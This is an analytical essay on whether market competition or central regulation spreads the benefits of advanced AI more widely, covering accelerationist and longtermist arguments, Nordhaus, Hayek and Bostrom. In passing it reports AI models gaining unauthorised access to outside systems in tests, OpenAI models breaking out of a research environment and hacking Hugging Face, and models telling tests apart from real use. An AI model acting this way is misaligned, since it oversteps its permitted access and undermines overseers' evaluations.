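# Market competition or central regulation: which spreads the benefits of advanced AI more widely?

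## What competition, regulation and broad benefit mean here

The debate over competition and regulation in advanced AI is about who should decide how the technology develops and who will get the wealth and power it brings. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as markets allow, with many developers and little regulation, and expect this to spread the gains more widely than any regulator could. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future, including whether humanity survives, are a key moral priority. Many of them worry that competition pushes developers to take risks that fall on everyone, so they favour central control, which means rules or institutions that decide for all developers what may be built. Others hold positions in between.

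Supporters of market competition and supporters of central regulation both say they want AI to benefit people broadly. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "competition", "regulation" and "benefit" can each mean several things.

### Who builds advanced AI, and how they earn money

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. In late 2026 the leading three are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The total number depends on how strictly the term is applied. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) instead described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly".

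These companies mostly sell access to models that run on computers they own or rent. Individuals pay a monthly subscription. Businesses pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, usually through a programming interface (API) that lets them build the model into their own products. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code, a programming agent, the biggest source of Anthropic's growth.

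*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI.

That comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). On Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualised revenue would have been about $70 billion rather than $50 billion. If the same ratio held for the quarter, its $10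 billion would be nearer $14 billion.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also compete with it for users, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

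Some developers give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among these developers. Lambert reserves "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, and few do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included everything the standard definition of open source requires.

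Open weights still change the market a good deal. Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, and the developer cannot take it back. Cloutier and colleagues reported that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing twice as much text a day in August as OpenAI's API had in late March. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones, though not by much. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured a lag of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December.

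### Three things people call competition

People who praise or fear "competition" in AI may mean how many developers there are, how intensely they compete, or how widely power is spread. These can change independently, and even in opposite directions.

A market with few developers can still be fiercely competitive. In the simplest textbook case, two sellers of an identical product undercut each other until the price falls to cost. AI models are not identical, but two companies seem to be enough for strong competition. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI then responded with new models and aggressive price cuts, and that its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter while Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to around 47%.

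Dispersal of power is about how many people can use the technology on their own terms or have a say in what it does. Adding developers helps less than one might expect, because a few people may control each one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by its seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake acts as a check by electing most of the directors, although in Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule it. If ten developers had founders in that position, about seventy people would make a great many of the decisions. An open-weight release disperses power without adding a developer, because anyone with the hardware can run a capable model.

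Accelerationists mostly value the numbers and dispersal of competitors, while longtermists worry about the intensity of competition. A rule requiring every developer to test for an extra month would reduce intensity and could leave numbers and dispersal roughly unchanged, unless the cost of the tests drove small developers out.

### Where markets fail

Economists usually give four reasons why a free market may produce a bad result even when everyone in it behaves sensibly.

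An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to consider it. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Any harm to the owners of those systems would be an externality, because they had not bought or agreed to anything.

Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost or to shut rivals out. Training a frontier model costs a lot before it brings in any sales, while serving each additional customer costs relatively little. If this pattern is strong enough, the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Firms elsewhere in the supply chain can also have market power. For example, a cloud provider that sells a developer's model alongside its own has an incentive to favour its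 own.

Hidden information means one side of a deal knows things the other cannot check. A business choosing between two models can easily compare their prices but can hardly tell which developer tested more carefully, so careful testing earns less than it should. AI developers may not fully know what their own models can do either. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

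Public goods are things that people can use without paying and without using them up, so private firms supply too little of them. Safety research is an example. A developer that publishes a method for detecting deception in a model has paid to develop something that all its rivals get free. Governments can fill such gaps. Mozilla notes that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

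None of this proves that a regulator would do better. Officials may know less than the companies do, and regulation can also fail through regulatory capture, in which it comes to serve the firms it regulates.

Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend another month testing it. Releasing now would gain it $10 million but create an expected harm of $30 million, say from a 3% chance that criminals find an ability the tests would have caught and do $1 billion of damage. Most of the damage would fall on strangers, which makes it an externality. The developer expects to bear only $5 million of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it expects a net gain of $5 million and releases the model, while society as a whole has an expected net loss of $20 million. This can happen even if nobody is malicious or wrong about the odds. In general, the developer releases whenever its share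 of the harm is less than its gain, and here it would have to bear more than a third of the harm before it chose to wait.

An accelerationist could fairly object that the example leaves out the users. Their consumer surplus is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay for a product and what they paid. If getting the model a month early gives them a surplus of 25, the net benefit to society becomes 10 + 25 − 30 = 5, and releasing early is the right decision. The decision therefore depends heavily on the surplus and the expected harm, neither of which appears in any company's accounts.

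A rival can change the developer's decision. Say the courts raise the developer's share of the harm to 12. With no rival, it would wait, because releasing early is worth only 10 to it. But if a rival is about to release, and waiting would lose the developer customers worth another 4, then releasing early is worth 14 and it goes ahead. This is racing, which means developing faster or less carefully than one would alone because a rival might get ahead. Economists have formal models of racing with more players and a wider range of choices. A common rule, which binds every developer at once, removes the extra 4 because no developer loses customers to a rival by obeying it.

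### The range of regulation

"Regulation" can mean anything from a duty to publish a document to a ban on private development. The table lists the main forms roughly in order of strength and shows how each would affect the example above, before the rival enters.

| Form | What it demands | Effect in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency duties | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Customers and insurers can see the risk and may charge for it |
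| Liability | Developers pay for harm their models cause | The developer's share rises from 5 towards 30, and above 10 it waits |
| Mandatory testing | Developers pass set tests before release | The extra month of testing happens whatever the developer prefers |
| Licensing | Developers get permission before they train or release a model | An official weighs the gains against the 30 |
| Caps on development | All developers stay below a limit on computing power or capability | A model above the limit does not exist to release |
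| Single public project | One national or international body trains all frontier models | One body makes the whole decision, with no rival to beat |

Regulation becomes central control at licensing, where someone other than the developer decides whether a model may go ahead. Licensing is only roughly a stricter measure than liability, since unlimited liability could deter developers more than a licence that officials grant to every applicant. But even unlimited liability is limited in practice, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and the disasters that longtermists fear most would leave no one alive to sue.

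Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage risk were still voluntary in February 2026, which puts most of the industry below the first row of the table. A few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into legal duties. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

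### Four tests of broad benefit

Broad benefit here means meeting four tests: the total gains are large, they are widely shared, catastrophe is avoided, and power does not pass to a few. The gains include new medicines and cheaper services as well as company profits. The catastrophes range from a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help to humanity losing control of AI systems altogether. Power is a separate test from the sharing of gains because people can receive a generous income from an institution over which they have no influence.

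An arrangement can pass one test and fail another. A single public project that paid every citizen an equal dividend would do well on distribution, and it might be careful because it would have no competitors to race. But whoever ran it would hold more power than any company does now. If every developer released its best model with open weights, power would disperse and prices would fall, but would-be bioterrorists would get the same models as everyone else. A private monopolist might be cautious and highly productive, but charge as much as its customers could bear.

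Many people already use AI, but use is uneven across countries. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some countries, more than half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

Much of the dispute is over how to weigh the tests against each other. A government can use taxes to correct an unfair distribution later, if it still has the power to do so, but extinction is irreversible. Longtermists therefore tend to put avoiding catastrophe first and will give up a good deal on the other tests. People who think the catastrophe is very unlikely, or that concentrated power is itself the most likely catastrophe, consider this a poor trade-off.

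### How the dispute arose, 2022 to 2024

The current debate took shape on Twitter. In May 2022, a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name poked fun at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to longtermism. In a 2023 discussion, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos said the founders had "decided to troll them a bit". Jezos and a co-author, bayeslord, also made a serious claim in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022. They argued that varied, competitive markets find what is useful better than "top-down optimal control", because planners' models are far too simple for the system they want to steer. The label began to reach the mainstream around the time OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman,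 in November 2023 and then reinstated him, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety tests (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models under their control and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). The bill combined transparency, testing and liability but did not require licensing.

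Wiener told the broadcaster KQED that dangers such as AI making it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon were "not science fiction at all". Much of the technology industry lobbied hard against the bill. In August, Wiener cut parts of it, including a proposed state Frontier Model Division. The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, as Bustamante records.

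Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, for different reasons from e/acc's. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

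## The accelerationist case for many competing developers

Newsom thought SB 1047 covered the wrong models. Accelerationists would have opposed a better-targeted bill too, because they doubt officials can know enough to write one, and they expect regulation to leave power with the companies already ahead.

Two texts set out most of the accelerationist case. Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote the first, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI startup Extropic, according to *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024). The second, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), is by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and lists Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of the cause. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has since made many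 of the same arguments about particular policies.

Verdon and bayeslord argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, that life, intelligence and capitalism grew out of this tendency, and that people should follow the "will of the universe" by speeding it up. Critics call this the naturalistic fallacy, because what the universe tends to do need not be good. Supporters of e/acc usually answer that fighting the universe is pointless, according to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*. This answer is weak, because people resist natural tendencies whenever they treat cancer, and a truly inevitable outcome would not need a movement to promote it.

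The economic arguments do not depend on the physics. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, called Andreessen's manifesto a credo and counted 113 uses of "we believe". That describes the style fairly, but serious economics supports several of the beliefs.

### Knowledge that no planner has

In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the central problem of an economy is how to use knowledge that no single person has. In his example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without needing to know why. A planner would have to find out what each manufacturer could use instead, and the facts would change in the meantime.

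Andreessen thinks this problem "overwhelms any centralized economic system", because the people closest to the buyer have the real information. The rise of programming agents somewhat supports this view, since an official allocating computing power in 2022 would have had no obvious way to foresee it.

Verdon and bayeslord add an argument from biology. Under Fisher's theorem of natural selection, the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They think the same holds for companies, so rules that make developers more alike slow improvement. They also argue that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and that a hierarchy cannot cope with corruption at the top. They think central planners would fail even with total surveillance, because the planners' models would still be too simple.

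Hayek's argument is a strong one against a single public project that decides what to train, but it gives little reason to oppose liability or mandatory testing. A regulator who requires a test before release does not need to know which products people want, just as a building inspector does not need to know how a family will use its rooms. Prices also leave out externalities. Hayek accepted both points in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that a ban on certain poisonous substances was compatible with competition and gave factory smoke as an example of a harm that prices do not reflect.

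Sacks answers that existing law already makes developers count the missing harms. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for help to "pace the frontier". According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that would supersede product liability. Liability fits well with Hayek's argument, since it leaves the developer to use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way of preventing harm. The European Union is also strengthening liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 standalone software falls under strict product liability, which makes a producer pay for damage from a defect even if the producer was not careless.

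Liability still does little about disasters too large for a developer to pay for. Sacks thinks fears of AI harming people are overblown, and said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". Anyone who takes such disasters more seriously than he does will find liability insufficient.

### How little innovators keep

Andreessen writes that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The number comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation between 1948 and 2001.

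Nordhaus used data on productivity, prices and profits for the whole non-farm business economy rather than tracing individual inventions. If innovators kept most of the gains, rising productivity would cut their costs much more than their prices, and profits would swell. He found that producers passed on nearly all of the savings. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and judged that this advantage faded by around 20% a year. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the analysis to major industries and reached the same conclusion.

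A simplified version of the calculation shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. Suppose the benefit to society lasts indefinitely while the innovator's share of it fades. If *s* is the initial share, *f* the rate at which it fades each year and *d* the rate at which one discounts future gains, then the innovator's share of the total is

*s* × *d* / (*d* + *f*)

With *s* at 7%, *f* at 20% and *d* at 9%, the result is about 2.2%.

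The values of *s* and *f* are averages over half a century of innovations, most of them easier to copy than a frontier model. If a developer with few rivals kept half the gain at first and lost only 5% of its advantage a year, the same formula would give it 32% of the total gain. The rest would go to "society", which includes the shareholders of every company that uses AI to cut its wage bill. Nordhaus's surplus also does not subtract harm to outsiders.

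Andreessen bases his argument about wages on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He concludes that a free market guarantees high employment whatever the technology. But while comparative advantage ensures that people have something to trade, they may not earn enough from it to live on, particularly if an AI system can do the same work for very little.

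Accelerationists have a better reply on market power. They argue that rivals copy AI unusually fast, as the short lag of the best open-weight models suggests. In Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks said open models offer 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. A developer whose advantage faded by 90% a year would end up with under 5% of the total, even if it kept half at the start.

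So the result depends mainly on how quickly rivals catch up. Andreessen's 50:1 ratio comes from past competition and cannot show that competition in AI will last.

### Rivals as a check on power

Many accelerationists fear that a single company, government or AI system will come to dominate. In August 2025, Sacks said the AI race was in a "Goldilocks" state, with five major American companies competing at the frontier and no monopoly that "vests all power and control in a single entity". A year later he wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, whereas Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

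Rivals could check each other in several ways. Customers can leave a developer that abuses its position. A government that wants to censor AI has to pressure several companies instead of one. If one company's system is used for an attack, others can defend themselves with systems of similar ability. According to an industry letter on open-weight models published by Microsoft (2026), concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "single points of failure", while open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities.

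These checks depend on the rivals staying roughly level, and Sacks himself warned that the situation could change. They also depend on defence keeping up with attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain who has debated Verdon, shares the fear of centralised power but would speed up defensive technologies and be more careful with other technologies.

A more basic problem is that each additional developer adds another chance for something to go badly wrong. Suppose each one has an independent 1% chance a year of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% a year with five developers and about 18% with twenty. Rivals can punish a bad release afterwards, but they can't undo permanent damage.

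Accelerationists can reply that central control has a similar weakness. If one body controls all frontier AI and makes a serious mistake, or falls into the wrong hands, no one else can correct it. They can also dispute the 1%. Many think markets make AI safer, because customers will not pay for a model that ignores instructions. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* identifies this belief in the "inherently aligning behavior of markets" as the main difference between the two sides.

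However, customers cannot reward careful testing that they cannot see. In 2025, Sacks was reassured that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives and needed heavy prompting. Kahn reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Sacks's reassurance now seems outdated, although the incident does not prove that the models had objectives of their own. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its training for two weeks, which an accelerationist could count as self-discipline.

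### The cost of waiting

Andreessen argues that slowing AI down would cause deaths, because AI could prevent deaths from causes ranging from car crashes to pandemics. He calls the preventable deaths that result from delay "a form of murder".

Some accelerationists make a more careful argument, aimed at longtermists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than faster progress, because the future could contain more than 10²³ human lives. These accelerationists first reply that nobody can predict effects that far ahead. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, and few people would accept a devastating war today for benefits in a billion years.

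They also say that AI differs from an asteroid, which might end intelligent life on Earth for good. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and could build a civilisation of their own. That would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive, but the far future would not be empty. On this view, we should weigh the risk to people alive today against the benefits to them.

The comparison does not always favour speed. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then result in 60 million avoidable deaths, or 0.75% of the world's population. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A one-year delay that removed ten points of risk would be well worthwhile, but a ten-year delay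 that removed one point would not. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points per year of delay.

Longtermists do not accept the restriction to people alive now. One long-run effect of human extinction is easy to forecast, which is that there would be no later human generations. An AI civilisation would make up for that loss only if its members had lives worth living, and nobody knows whether they would.

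Accelerationists reply that delaying powerful AI is justified only if it makes the eventual outcome better, and they doubt that it would. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Accelerationists think AI is improving in the same way, with each generation of models following users' wishes more reliably.

This is a reasonable account of how most technologies became safe, but accidents with those technologies left many survivors who could learn from them. The models' good record is also harder to interpret now that they can more often distinguish tests from real use. The harm from delay is a reason to develop AI quickly, but by itself it doesn't support having many developers, since a well-funded government monopoly could also move quickly.

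### Rules that protect the companies already ahead

Andreessen's list of enemies includes "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels", and he expects regulation to produce them. The simplest mechanism is a fixed cost. If complying with a rule costs $5 million a year, a startup with $10 million in revenue loses half of it, while a company with $10 billion loses 0.05% and may even welcome the rule.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing this on purpose. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying that the company was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mostly to blame for state regulation that was hurting startups. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a similar charge in 2026. Its article *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* suggests that safety advocates may get "regulatory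 capture that cements one or two current leaders". The article also notes that the White House blocked Anthropic's Fable model over the company's protests, which would be surprising if Anthropic had captured its regulator.

Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the computing power needed to train and run it. If he is right, removing regulation would not remove the concentration. Kahn, who reported the exchange, pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though a sandwich shop there faces more rules than an AI developer does. Kahn conceded that big chains find the rules easier to follow.

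Exemptions help only if the threshold is set at the right level. On 30 November 2026, Sacks attacked a proposal for safety rules to begin applying at 10²⁵ operations of computing. Leading models use roughly 10²⁷, so the rules would reach developers using a hundredth as much computing, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This is a good objection to the number, but a higher threshold, or one that rose with the frontier, would largely meet it.

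Open-weight models are a harder case, because some are close to the frontier and a size exemption would not cover them. A report on the trading platform Webull describes Sacks's fear that a voluntary standards body would be a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The voluntary body's standards could later become law. If they required developers to monitor or withdraw their models, no open-weight developer could comply, since "you can't roll it back". Regulation might then eliminate the main source of cheap competition, even if no company planned it. But the main safety worry about open weights is also that a dangerous model cannot be recalled, so exempting them would give up some of the protection.

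### Where accelerationists disagree

The two founding texts differ about whom acceleration is for. Andreessen says the union of technology and markets may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Verdon and bayeslord say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread through space. The movement's followers are divided too. In *What is up with e/acc*, one commenter says most of them simply like new technology and expect it to give everyone longer, better lives. Another replies that many are more interested in AI as humanity's successor. The second group might count a future in which AI systems flourished and people did not as a success, but it would not benefit people broadly.

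They also disagree about nations. Verdon and bayeslord are drawn to the idea of many "network states" that compete for members. Andreessen wants America and its allies to be militarily strong, and warns that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. Two employees of his firm, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), make a related case for openness in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They expect open tools to become the foundation for the work of startups and researchers around the world.

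National rivalry is hard to reconcile with the idea that more competitors are always welcome. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat American systems on several benchmarks in July 2026, Sacks called it "concerning" and used it to argue for a hands-off approach at home, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). If dispersed power were the only aim, a strong new rival would have been good news. But Sacks has not been consistently hawkish, as he had pushed to loosen export controls on powerful chips to China, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

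The coalition also disagrees about the state's role in the AI industry. Ma (2026) reported that Sacks opposed giving the federal government equity stakes in top AI companies, while President Trump hinted that he liked the idea. Sacks still relies on the state to enforce product liability and antitrust law, but Andreessen writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", which, if true, would make antitrust law largely unnecessary.

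Public research is another point of difference. James Pethokoukis, who defended the manifesto in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, gives government a "big role" in funding basic research that businesses tend to neglect. Nordhaus's estimate supports him, because if innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, private companies will pass up many projects that are worthwhile for society.

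## The longtermist case for central control of advanced AI

Most longtermists agree with accelerationists that competition usually gives people better and cheaper technology. They treat advanced AI as an exception because a mistake with it could be permanent.

Longtermists argue for central control roughly as follows. Avoiding extinction matters far more than getting the benefits of AI early. Some technologies are so dangerous that one careless or malicious user could cause a catastrophe. The more developers decide for themselves what to release, the more likely one of them is to make a serious mistake. So someone should be able to decide for all of them. Nick Bostrom wrote or co-wrote the best-known papers behind the first three steps, but he is much less sure about the last.

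### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by estimating the loss from delaying space settlement. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would at first seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed technology up.

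But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay removes only a small part of the usable future, while extinction removes all of it. If that future is a billion years long and equally valuable throughout, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. "Existential risk" here covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential.

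The conclusion depends on counting people in the distant future as fully as people today. If we discount future well-being by 1% a year, a one-year delay reduces the total by about 1%, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of one year rather than 10 million years. Utilitarians commonly reject this discounting. At that rate, one death today would matter as much as about 150 deaths 500 years from now.

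Bostrom's figure also covers only how much delay a reduction in risk would be worth. It doesn't show whether any particular delay would reduce the risk, or whether governments would use the time better than companies.

### Technologies that scattered actors cannot contain

The second step comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, since they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed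 all the glass, and a few people would have used it whatever the penalty.

Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

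Many separate actors are poorly placed to manage such a technology because safety depends on the worst of them. One developer's caution achieves little if less careful developers soon have the same ability. Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut this type of risk by only 5–10%, because one such person is enough if the technology is sufficiently powerful.

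For biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to own a synthesis machine. The equivalent for AI would be to offer the most capable models only through monitored services and ban their open-weight release. That would restrict access a good deal, but it would not require a single developer.

Complete protection would require far more. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and computers checking the recordings for signs of an attack. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such surveillance because he considers them well known, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The paper therefore gives a reason to want more control if a black ball exists, but it does not show that AI is one. Advanced AI might also help defend against other black balls.

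### When well-meaning developers decide separately

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in wild rabbits, and only one had to do so for the damage to occur. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the value of acting decides for everyone.

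Suppose several developers can each build a model that would be disastrous to release, and each has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. With *N* developers, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 5%, the chance is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. No developer in this example is selfish or reckless. Racing would increase the chance further by raising *p*.

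The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all developers made the same mistakes, the chance of at least one bad release would stay at 5% however many developers there were. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since they use similar methods and tests and hire each other's staff. Suppose the standard tests are misleading one time in ten, each developer then has a 50% chance of releasing the model, and no one errs otherwise. Each developer is still wrong 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one bad release is about 10%, whether there are five developers or twenty.

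Correlated errors weaken the case for a regulator too. If five developers with independent errors had to follow a majority vote, the chance of a bad release would fall from 23% to about 0.1%. In the example with misleading tests, the vote would only reduce it from about 10% to 5%. A regulator who relied on the same tests would do no better. Central control helps most when it brings in judgements that differ from the developers'.

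Giving many parties a veto causes the opposite problem. If each of five governments can block a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, the public loses 23% of the good models. Bostrom and colleagues cite as examples treaties that every signatory must ratify and vetoes in the UN Security Council. They also note that obeying national law may only move the curse to the level of countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. Many longtermists want international rules for this reason.

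*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists several people who were right to defy those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle of deferring to the group would have done more good than harm in the past. But a hospital could have dropped hand-washing if it had failed, whereas nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The curse is therefore a much stronger argument for collective decisions about irreversible steps than for collective control of everything developers do.

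### From licences to a worldwide halt

Longtermists have proposed forms of central control that vary widely in strength, and licensing is the mildest. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of AI companies, proposed safety standards for frontier models and suggested licensing as one way to enforce them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who is not usually counted as a longtermist, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom thinks rules that allow development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

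A cap on computing power avoids some of that difficulty, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres far more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of what leading models now use. The main weakness is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap becomes looser every year unless governments lower it or restrict research as well. If governments later lifted the cap, developers could apply years of improvements in hardware and algorithms all at once, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

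In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else and share the benefits. This would remove both racing and the unilateralist's curse if every capable country joined. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for a project led by the US government instead. That might end racing between American companies, but it would probably intensify the race with China.

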